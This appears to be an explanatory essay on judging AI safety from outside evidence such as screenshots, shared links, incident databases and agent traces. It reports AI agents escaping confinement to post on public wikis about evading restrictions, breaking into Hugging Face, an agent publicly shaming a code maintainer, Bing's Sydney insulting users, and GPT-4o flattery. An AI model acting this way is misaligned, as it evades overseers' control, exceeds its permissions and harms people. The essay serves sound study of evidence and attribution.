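# Inferring AI safety properties from public deployment behaviour and user-reported incidents

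## What outsiders can observe, and what they try to conclude from it

AI companies test their systems before release and publish some of the results. Once people start using a system, evidence also accumulates outside the company. Users post screenshots of strange or alarming answers, journalists write about them, people who were harmed describe what happened, and volunteers collect the reports in databases. Readers then draw conclusions about safety, for example that a chatbot is dangerous for lonely teenagers, or that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) is too reckless to have access to a company's files.

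Outside evidence comes from people who can observe a released system but cannot see the developer's logs, the internal tests, or the model's weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Such evidence has revealed real problems. Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, on 7 February 2023, and within ten days users and reporters had made its hostile replies notorious, as the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) shows. But readers of a viral post see one conversation out of millions, which somebody chose to publish, and often only part of it.

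### Kinds of outside evidence

Much of the material consists of transcripts, which are records of what a user and an AI system wrote or did. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for transcripts of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' wishes. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model flagged 183,420 as possibly relevant, and 698 distinct incidents remained after a stronger model scored the evidence and the researchers merged duplicates.

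Some of those posts included screenshots and others included shared links. A screenshot can show anything on a screen, including an agent working in a programmer's terminal, and the person who posts it often explains what went wrong. But it may leave out the earlier messages, the date, the model version and any number of attempts that gave unremarkable answers, and anyone can doctor it. A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own site. The copy usually includes much more of the exchange, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say users cannot fake it. Even in an authentic conversation, though, the user may have asked for the alarming answer.

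When a chatbot has its own account on a social network, as xAI's Grok has on X, anyone can read its replies and the posts it answered. But outsiders cannot see what other text the operator's software gave it, or how the same bot behaves in private conversations. People who publish jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to produce what its safeguards should refuse, tend to include the wording that worked and leave out their failed attempts.

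Victims can describe the harm they suffered but may not know what led to it. The highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild* came to light through a victim's account. An AI agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. After the project rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh could describe what the agent had done, but not what its owner had told it to do. That became public only because the owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this. Many victims never get to give their own account. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, but its accounts come from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, and none come from the children themselves.

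Agents also leave traces on the websites they visit. In September 2026 researchers reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had made thousands of edits to DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, where they shared answers to tasks and ways round their restrictions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI disputed that this was hacking. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unpublished edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and notes left by other agents "likely operated by OpenAI". Such hedging is typical of these reports, because the owner of a website can see what was written there but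 has to infer whose agent wrote it, and cannot see the task it was working on. According to one news report in the database, OpenAI was running the wiki agents internally. Traces can therefore expose systems that no outsider could have tested, but in those cases they are poor evidence about the products on sale.

Incident databases gather all of this at second hand. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, where human editors check them. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly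 have led to an incident. The automated method is fast but makes mistakes. For example, the OECD's monitor has two entries for the DSEWiki affair, with machine-written summaries that disagree about when it began. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024. The AI Incident Database gives 24 May 2026. A count of the OECD's entries by year would therefore include the affair twice, both times in the wrong year.

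The databases' omissions are a bigger problem than their errors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases depend on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They also tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce an event that a journalist could report. Even a well-documented entry seldom contains the evidence an investigator would want first. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public data usually excludes an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

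### What lies behind a single output

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question asked twice. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the answers often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally changes which token is most probable.

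Models can also vary in whether they refuse the same harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds (the starting values for the random draws). For 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, the model refused on some runs and complied, wholly or in part, on others. Some of this variation comes from inconsistent grading by the language model that judged the answers, and larger commercial models may be steadier. Still, if a reader retypes a prompt from a viral screenshot and the model refuses, the refusal is very weak evidence that the screenshot is fake.

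The user's message is also only part of what the model receives. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user usually cannot see. It may give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. Changing a few lines of it can change the answers every user gets. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a modified system prompt.

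The model is the trained network, while the deployed system also includes the system prompt, tools, filters and the surrounding software that assembles the input and passes on the output. The same model can behave quite differently in a bank's help desk and in a companion app. A company can also change the system prompt or a filter overnight without changing the product's name or the model's weights. All outside evidence comes from observing a deployed system, but people very often use it to draw conclusions about the model.

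### Four claims from one screenshot

Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot threatening to send the user's private messages to their employer. The post can be evidence for four different claims.

An existence claim holds that the system produced the behaviour at least once. It is the weakest claim that someone might draw from a screenshot of a chatbot threatening blackmail, and it requires proof that the screenshot is genuine, such as a shared link or confirmation from the company's logs. If the user had first asked the chatbot to play a blackmailer in a story, the chatbot still produced the threat, but the screenshot shows only that it will write a blackmailer's lines on request. Shaping an output through earlier messages, role-play, hidden settings or repeated attempts is known as steering, and an existence claim is of little use unless it states how far the user steered the system.

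The claim that the chatbot "keeps threatening people" is a rate claim, meaning that it is about how often a behaviour occurs in a stated population of uses. Supporting it requires the total number of uses in that population, which is the denominator, and a count of all the failures among them, including those that nobody posted. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for specifying what is being counted: "Among these subjects who meet this condition, how many such events occur per period?" Here the question might be, "Among conversations in which a user threatens to complain about the chatbot, how many per month contain a threat in return?" The rate can depend heavily on the population chosen. For example, threats might occur in one conversation in a million overall but in one in a hundred of the long, angry ones. Outsiders rarely have the company's figures, but they can write a set of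 prompts in advance, run them all and count the failures, which gives a rate for those prompts.

A causal claim is about which part of the system or situation produced the behaviour. The cause might be training data full of blackmail plots, a system prompt that told the chatbot to be combative, or a web page with hidden instructions that the chatbot had just read. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a matched control, a second test condition that differs from the first only in the suspected cause. To test the system prompt, for example, the investigator would run the same conversation many times with the combative line and many times without it, because random sampling makes single runs differ. Even insiders find this hard. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI had the training records and the weights, but according to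 Ezell and colleagues, its explanation remained a hypothesis. It suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery.

The boldest reading of the screenshot is that the model blackmails people. This is a disposition claim, meaning a claim about what a model tends to do across situations, including ones nobody has observed. Supporting it requires evidence from many situations that differ in wording, subject and system prompt, and in which nobody invited the threat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues repeat a common criticism of laboratory experiments on AI deception, that they may show what a model can do when deliberately prompted but leave open what it is inclined to do. They argue that records from real use are better evidence of inclination. That seems right when the record shows an ordinary user with an ordinary task. The argument fails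 for transcripts in which the user steered the model towards the behaviour, because these have the same weakness as contrived experiments and are usually less well documented.

The four do not form a ladder. A company may know precisely how often its chatbot threatens users and have no idea why.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Whichever claim is at stake, there is a standard way to measure how far an observation should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

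likelihood ratio = P(evidence | unsafe) / P(evidence | safe)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is unsafe given the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Even a shocking incident favours "unsafe" only to the extent that it is more probable from an unsafe system than from a safe one.

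The evidence here is only that at least one screenshot of such a threat appeared within a month. In this example, an unsafe system would lead to one with probability 0.99. A sound system with a billion users might lead to one with probability 0.9, because among so many people somebody will run into a very rare failure, provoke one or fake one. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1, so a reader who had put the chance that the system is unsafe at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) should now put it at about 21.6 per cent.

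If users act independently, the figure of 0.9 for a sound system requires only about one in 430 million of them to produce and publicise such a picture in the month. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, however dangerous the alternative system is.

Suppose instead that a hospital tries out a chatbot in 1,000 conversations, and that any patient it threatened would say so publicly. A "sound" system makes a threat in one conversation in a million, and an "unsafe" system does so in one in a thousand. The chance of at least one threat is then about 0.001 for the sound system and 0.63 for the unsafe one, a ratio of roughly 630. After a report of a threat, the same reader should raise their probability that the system is unsafe from 20 per cent to more than 99. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody fakes a screenshot of a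 threat, whichever system the hospital has, the ratio drops to about 58. The screenshot is still strong evidence, but much weaker than before, because a hoax is now the most likely source of such a screenshot if the system is sound.

The ratio also depends on which hypotheses the reader compares. If OpenAI's agents had no means of writing to the public internet, it would be almost impossible for them to make thousands of edits on a German wiki. If the edits are correctly attributed to them, they are overwhelming evidence that the agents' confinement failed. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI's chatbot deceives its customers, because the edits could easily have appeared either way.

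Estimating the ratio for a real report requires working out how many reports to expect. The expected number of genuine public reports is the product of four quantities: the number of times people use the system, the share of those uses in which the prompt and whatever the user and operator have placed before it invite the behaviour, the probability that the deployed system then produces the bad output, and the probability that somebody notices it and makes it public. Forged reports add to this number. Readers see only the reports, and ten of them could come from a dangerous system with few users or from a safe one with a billion.

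## Checking that a transcript or post is genuine

In the hospital example, a 1 per cent chance of a hoax made the report of a threat more than ten times weaker as evidence. On a public platform the chance is often higher, and reports can mislead in other ways. Somebody may have altered a genuine transcript or cut the messages that explain it. Readers may credit an AI with words that a person wrote, or blame one company for what another company's AI wrote. These possibilities need separate checks. For example, a screenshot may match the post on the website exactly, but the post may still have been written by a person pretending to be a bot.

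### Fake and genuine AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google announced that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are answers that a language model writes from search results. Users soon posted screenshots of bizarre answers, and Google said that month that many of the screenshots were fake. Some were obvious jokes. Others appeared to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, which Google said had never appeared.

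Google also confirmed two answers that sounded at least as unlikely. Its answer about how many rocks a person should eat was based on satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Its advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue came from a discussion forum. A reader who judged the screenshots by plausibility would have got these wrong, since bad advice about smoking in pregnancy is, if anything, easier to believe than advice about eating rocks.

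Google had an interest in calling the worst screenshots fake. But its denial is more credible because it alone had records of what its system had displayed, and it admitted that some embarrassing answers were real. Outsiders still could not verify the denial, because Google's statement included no records.

Google advised readers to run the search themselves. Getting the same answer was good evidence that a screenshot was genuine, but getting a different one was much weaker evidence that it was fake, because Google was changing the system at the time. By the date of its statement, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums, and had removed some answers individually. Anyone who searched for the rocks answer after that might well have concluded that a genuine screenshot was fake.

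### Screenshots and shared links

Forging a screenshot of a chatbot takes little skill. A user can retype any text on a page with a web browser's developer tools, and the page keeps the right fonts, colours and layout. A screenshot of the altered page has no traces of image editing for an expert to find. Cropping a screenshot is even easier and can be just as misleading.

A shared link is much better evidence than a screenshot that the chatbot wrote the words, as long as the reader opens the link and checks that the address belongs to the company. A screenshot of a shared page is no better evidence than any other screenshot.

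Even a genuine link can leave out things that shaped the answer. Many chatbots let users write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and some also carry over "memories" from earlier chats. OpenAI has placed a notice on shared ChatGPT conversations saying that they may reflect the link creator's personalised data, which readers cannot see and which can change the answers considerably. If a user's custom instructions told the chatbot to answer every question about the weather with a threat, the shared page would accurately show an innocent question followed by a threat, but not the instructions that caused it.

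Users can also edit a conversation legitimately. ChatGPT lets them rewrite an earlier message and get a new reply as often as they like, and the shared copy shows only the version they ended up with. Someone who needed thirty attempts to get an alarming answer can share a conversation that appears to have taken one. A shared link is therefore strong evidence that the system gave the answer at least once, but poor evidence of how much the user steered it.

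An investigator who has only a link can ask the user for screenshots of the custom instructions and memory settings, but screenshots are easy to forge. A better check is to enter the same messages many times in a new account with no custom instructions or memory. If the threat never appears, hidden settings become a more likely explanation, although chance or a later change to the system could also be the reason.

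### Cryptographic proof of a web session

If a system has no share button, a user can't prove what the server sent just by saving the encrypted traffic. When a browser connects to a website, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two agree on secret keys for encrypting messages and detecting tampering. Both sides hold the same keys, so either could produce a correctly protected reply. The browser can attribute the reply to the server because the browser did not write it, but nobody else can rule out that the user's computer forged it.

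TLSNotary, an open-source project, adds a third party, the notary, to the user's session with the server. The user's computer and the notary each hold a share of the keys, so the user cannot forge a reply from the server without the notary's help. The notary signs a digital fingerprint of the session without seeing the text. The user can later reveal some or all of the text, with a proof that it matches the fingerprint.

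If the notary did not collude with the user, the proof shows that the server at a given address sent this text at about a given time. In 2024, a user could have used such a proof to show that an answer about dogs in cars really came from Google. But the proof covers only what passed between the browser and the server in that session, and the user chooses which parts to reveal. It would not disclose the system prompt, memories stored on the server, or earlier sessions in which the reported behaviour did not occur. For most chats it would add little to a shared link, unless the company has deleted the shared page or never offered one.

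The technique has attracted interest mainly from cryptocurrency developers, who want users to be able to prove facts about their bank or other online accounts. It is not widely used for chatbot transcripts. One obstacle is that the user has to start the notary before the strange answer arrives, and most people who post such answers were not expecting them.

### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

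Anyone can usually look up the text of a public post attributed to an agent, but it is harder to establish who wrote it. Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a private language. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning a point at which AI progress escapes human control.

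Doubts about the posts followed within days. Huamani (2026) noted in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be role-playing as AIs on the site. Li lists several investigations showing how easy this was. The security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database unprotected, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked into several of the most popular screenshots and found that some led back to human marketing accounts, while others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

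Some Moltbook screenshots were invented, and people wrote some of the real posts, but software did write many others. The blog post *Best Of Moltbook* argues that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for humans to have written them all. Its author's own agent, when asked to take part, produced comments much like the others. Still, the author warned that a human might have started any particularly interesting post. Both points seem right. A comment picked at random was probably written by a machine, but the posts that went viral were far from a random selection, and people with something to sell had a reason to write posts that would spread.

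### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents following instructions a person had just given. The method relies on what Li calls the heartbeat. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell the agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm.

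To measure regularity, Li took the times between each agent's successive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean gives the coefficient of variation, which allows comparison between agents that post often and agents that post rarely. Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, and the coefficient is about 0.2. Another agent posts several times in quick succession and then goes quiet, with intervals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its coefficient is about 1.7.

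Li treated agents below 0.5 (the regular group) as probably autonomous and agents above 1.0 (the irregular group) as probably prompted by people, with a mixed group in between. Of the 22,020 agents in the data, 7,807 had made the three or more posts that Li required. About 27 per cent of these were regular, 37 per cent mixed and 37 per cent irregular.

Li acknowledges that irregular posting can have other causes, such as personality settings that make an agent post in bursts or a computer going offline. Li therefore checked whether irregular agents also differed in other ways, and found slight differences. The share of agents whose owners' X accounts had no followers rose from 18.3 per cent among the most regular agents to 28.5 per cent among the most irregular. Promotional and task-related wording, which Li took as a sign of human direction, also became more common, but the timing categories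 accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the wording scores. This suggests that timing carries some information about human involvement in general, but is little help in deciding whether a person was behind any particular agent.

Li used a shutdown as a further test. Moltbook went offline because of the security breach at the turn of the month and came back about 44 hours later, on 3 February. The site had cancelled every agent's login token, so each owner had to reconnect the agent by hand. Li expected the agents with closely involved owners to return first. Irregular timing appeared in 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

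This is a natural experiment in the sense that Li did not choose when the shutdown happened or whom it affected. The difference is large but harder to interpret. A quick reconnection shows that the owner was paying attention. Such an owner may be more likely to tell the agent what to post, or may simply check each morning that it is still running.

The comparison is also fair only if the calculation leaves out the shutdown. Suppose an agent has posted exactly every four hours, giving ten equal intervals, and then cannot post for 44 hours. Including that gap raises its coefficient from 0 to about 1.5, well into the irregular group, although no human has prompted anything. Every agent that posted before the shutdown and returned immediately afterwards has such a gap in its history, while agents that never returned do not.

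Li examined the first agent to post about each of six viral phenomena, including the claims of consciousness, the religion and the hostility towards humans. Three agents posted at irregular times, one had mixed timing, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

The six cases alone cannot support so strong a conclusion, and only four of them had a usable result. Among four agents picked at random from those Li could classify, there is about a one in seven chance that at least three would be irregular, and a nearly 30 per cent chance that none would be in the regular group. So this pattern could quite easily have arisen even if viral topics had no particular connection with human prompting. Stewart's tracing of individual screenshots and the discovery that anyone could post as any agent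 make the case for human involvement much stronger.

The timing of a post is at best evidence of what triggered it, not of who wrote it. An owner may have prompted an irregularly timed post by typing "go and post something" and left the rest to the model. An owner can also write a manifesto, or instructions to found a religion, and have the agent post on a regular schedule. Irregular timing doesn't even prove that a person was involved. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random one time in four would have a coefficient of about 0.87, near the top of the mixed group, and one that is busy on some days and silent on others could easily exceed 1.0.

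Li estimates that signs of human influence halve about every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. If that is right, a person might start a topic and the agents might continue it largely by themselves. However, 93.8 per cent of comments were direct replies to a post, so there were few long exchanges in which this could happen. Four accounts that appeared to act together produced 32 per cent of all comments, so a large number of comments did not necessarily reflect independent opinions.

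### What an agent's owner can add

Sometimes the person behind an agent comes forward. Gizmodo describes an agent that published a complaint about its treatment after Wikipedia banned it. Its owner later told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, which nobody could have learned from the complaint itself. His statement makes the complaint much less interesting as evidence about AI, because it is not unusual for a language model to write an indignant post when its owner suggests one.

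In the matplotlib case of February 2026, a blog post attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down an AI agent's code. The post was public, so its existence was not in doubt, but readers could not tell whether the agent had decided to attack him or had been ordered to by its owner. A person angry about the rejection could also have written the post and let the agent take the blame.

The standing instructions that the owner later released contain no explicit order to attack, which makes it more likely that the agent chose the attack itself but does not prove it. The owner chose what to publish, had a reason to prefer a story in which the agent acted alone, and could easily have edited the text file. More importantly, standing instructions would not include a short message sent on the day, like the one the owner of the Wikipedia agent may have sent.

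The agent's full session log would be much better evidence, since it would show every message the owner sent and every step the agent took between the rejection and the blog post. If the owner used a commercial model, the company that supplied it might also have a copy of those exchanges that the owner could not alter. Without such records, outsiders can be confident that the post appeared under the agent's name and attacked a real person, but their evidence that nobody asked for the attack is the owner's word and a file consistent with it.

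### Tracing the German wiki posts to OpenAI

The main question about the messages on DSEWiki, the German programming wiki, was whose agents had written them; few people suspected humans. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September 2026 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, drawing on an investigation by Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three colleagues. These researchers had found the messages on the public internet and had to work out where they came from without access to OpenAI's systems.

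The record was unusually complete because a wiki keeps earlier versions of its pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. They found about 17,000 posts by agents on DSEWiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and roughly 18,000 including other sites. They published what they had collected, so others could examine more than a handful of screenshots.

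Software had clearly written the messages. They arrived faster than people could type, the writers called themselves agents, and the messages dealt with the sort of technical questions AI companies set when they train and test models. But many companies run such tests, so this narrowed the possible sources only to organisations with large numbers of agents.

The agents used more than 3,700 names, and about half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a connection with OpenAI. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because anyone can type any name into a wiki, and a rival or prankster who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have chosen names like these. Language models are also unreliable about their own origins, and models from other companies have sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT.

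The internet addresses are harder to invent. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computing power and that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Suppose that one in five of the other organisations that might have run these agents would have used Azure. Even if OpenAI were certain to use it, the addresses would be only five times as probable if the agents belonged to OpenAI as if they belonged to one of the others. That supports a suspicion that OpenAI ran the agents but is far from enough to establish it.

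The visits from OpenAI were the best of the outside evidence. The wiki's logs first showed visits from addresses on the company's San Francisco network on 21 June, with pages browsed as a person would browse them. The editing stopped the next day. It is much harder for an outsider to appear to be on OpenAI's network than to rent a machine from Microsoft. OpenAI's staff might have visited for another reason, such as hearing that somebody else's agents were using the company's name. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that the agents stopped a day later, after making about 13,000 edits in the previous week and continuing even while a moderator deleted their pages.

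The timing is a little less neat than this suggests, because the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, includes one last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic. OpenAI may have stopped one set of agents and not another, or restarted some of them. The burst is stronger evidence against a single, complete shutdown than against the link to OpenAI.

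A hoax was also unlikely because DSEWiki offered almost no audience, which is what the people behind Moltbook's viral posts wanted. A hoaxer would have had to produce thousands of dull messages about timed research questions, then wait more than two months for researchers to find them. Two anonymous sources also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Readers cannot check those sources, but their account does not depend on the names or the server logs.

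Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the incident the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI refers to "our agents" and says that they "wrote to several internet sites". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the researchers' attribution to OpenAI as an educated guess that the company later confirmed. The European Commission soon provided a second confirmation, saying that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

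This settles the main question of attribution, because a company has little reason to accept blame for thousands of messages that somebody else's agents wrote. But OpenAI did not say in the statement how many of the posts came from its agents, when it had learned of them, or why the agents acted as they did. The researchers had only the posts, while OpenAI had the agents' chain of thought. Outsiders could therefore be much more confident about what the agents had written, and eventually about whose agents they were, than about what led to each message.

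### The later finds

After the report came out, volunteers began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six sets of investigators. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to put the number above ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim.

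Many of the investigators searched other sites for strings of data that had appeared on the German wiki at around the same time. A long, meaningless string is unlikely to turn up in two places by chance, so an exact match is good evidence that the messages are connected, but it does not by itself identify a company. The link to OpenAI comes from DSEWiki, where the evidence is strong, and extends to the other site only if the same agents wrote both messages and nobody copied them. After 4 September, anyone could copy a string from the published data and plant it elsewhere, but a match on a page that had not changed since June cannot be an imitation of the report.

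Other matches were looser. Some investigators relied on similar usernames, or on messages about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. If a question came from a test that several companies use, agents from any of them could have been looking for the answer. Investigators also traced some of the activity to Azure addresses, which has the same weakness. A single loose match should leave the reader unsure, though several on one page can add up to a convincing case.

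Investigators have less evidence when they find only a few edits. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On DSEWiki, the researchers could see patterns across thousands of edits and watch what happened after OpenAI's visits. With 30 edits, or three, they usually have to rely on a matching name or string.

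This may be why reporters described the finds differently. Satter and Seetharaman wrote of OpenAI's agents, and Nolan of agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". Axios reported that a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. But most of the finds were only a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and most had not yet been traced to any company. One volunteer had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for odd names and repeated phrases. A search like this produces leads quickly but will also turn up coincidences, so somebody has to check each result by hand.

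OpenAI's replies did not resolve the uncertainty. Axios reported that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own reference to "several internet sites", though OpenAI did not name them. When Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used, OpenAI did not answer directly. It said that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that its agents had broken into in July. That reply could be true whether or not a small chemistry wiki was on OpenAI's private list. On 16 September, OpenAI set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* how it would disclose unexpected behaviour by its models, and published six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months.

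A website's owner can check activity on the site better than a volunteer can, because the owner has the server logs. The Wikimedia Foundation has published a list of edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Greig reports that the foundation also attributes millions of automated requests to them, and says that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment. The foundation's findings rest on better records than most of the volunteers' finds, but they lack the confirmation that OpenAI gave for the German wiki.

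Wikimedia also complained about the amount of work the investigation took, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. A company could do this by having its agents digitally sign each request, so that websites could check the signature against the company's published key. A valid signature would be far better evidence than a name or an Azure address, but a missing one would prove very little, because an agent that had found an unintended way to post might not sign its messages, and a person pretending to be an agent wouldn't either.

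## How the conversation shapes the output: Bing Chat's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that his wife did not. The transcript was genuine; the newspaper published all of it, and Microsoft's chief technology officer discussed it on the record. Readers still disagreed about what it meant, because Roose had spent much of the conversation asking the chatbot about its dark side. Most of the famous Sydney transcripts raise the same difficulty to some degree, and readers have to judge how much of the chatbot's behaviour the user prompted.

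### How users set the scene

A language model continues the text it receives, so everything earlier in a conversation affects the next reply. A leading question is the simplest way to use this. "Are you angry that your makers gave you rules?" presupposes that the chatbot has feelings, and an answer that accepts this premise is often a more natural continuation than one that corrects it. In role-play, as in the earlier blackmailer example, the user supplies a whole character for the model to play.

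Long conversations can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. The chatbot's replies become part of the text it continues, so a slightly irritable reply makes a more irritable one more likely. A reader who sees only the last screen of a thirty-exchange conversation may think an outburst was spontaneous.

Some of what shapes a chatbot's reply never appears on the screen, such as custom instructions, which shared links leave out. Web search mattered more for Bing. A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to its input, so an article about the chatbot can influence a reply even if the user has never read it.

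A user can also just keep trying. If a prompt produces some behaviour with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

P(at least one hit in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100, and 95 per cent in 300. A user who tries 300 times is therefore nearly sure to get a screenshot of it, and ten such users together are nearly sure to get one of a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts.

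How much the screenshot tells a reader about the system depends heavily on how many times the user tried. Suppose a bad system gives the alarming answer half the time and a better one gives it 1 per cent of the time. If the user tried once, the screenshot is 50 times as probable from the bad system. If the user tried 300 times and would have posted any alarming answer, it is only about 1.05 times as probable, so the reader learns almost nothing about which system produced it.

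The formula assumes that attempts are identical and independent. Real users change the wording after a failure and keep whatever worked, which raises p as they go. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, described doing this with Bing and compared it to a video game in which the player restarts after each death but keeps some upgrades. He had to learn how to "unlock" the Sydney personality, and sometimes a web search mid-chat brought back the ordinary search assistant, so he had to start again.

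### A complaint from India

The earliest known Sydney transcript predates the publicity about the chatbot. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot was misbehaving. According to The Decoder, Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot project, was better than it. The chatbot became rude, and when Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it replied that nobody would listen. Fortune (2023) quoted its line "you are irrelevant and doomed". *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior".

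Gupta was not a neutral tester. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that he grew more aggressive as he became frustrated, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. But he did not ask it to play a villain or talk about its secret desires. He said a rival was better and that he would complain, as customers often do.

This complaint is more valuable than most later reports because it dates from November, when there were no viral Sydney stories for Gupta to imitate or for the chatbot to find on the web. He doesn't seem to have been looking for an audience, since the post attracted little notice until Ben Schmidt, a designer at the data company Nomic, found it the following February. The post was on Microsoft's own forum, where a hoaxer would have had trouble backdating it. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but Willison links to an archived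 copy.

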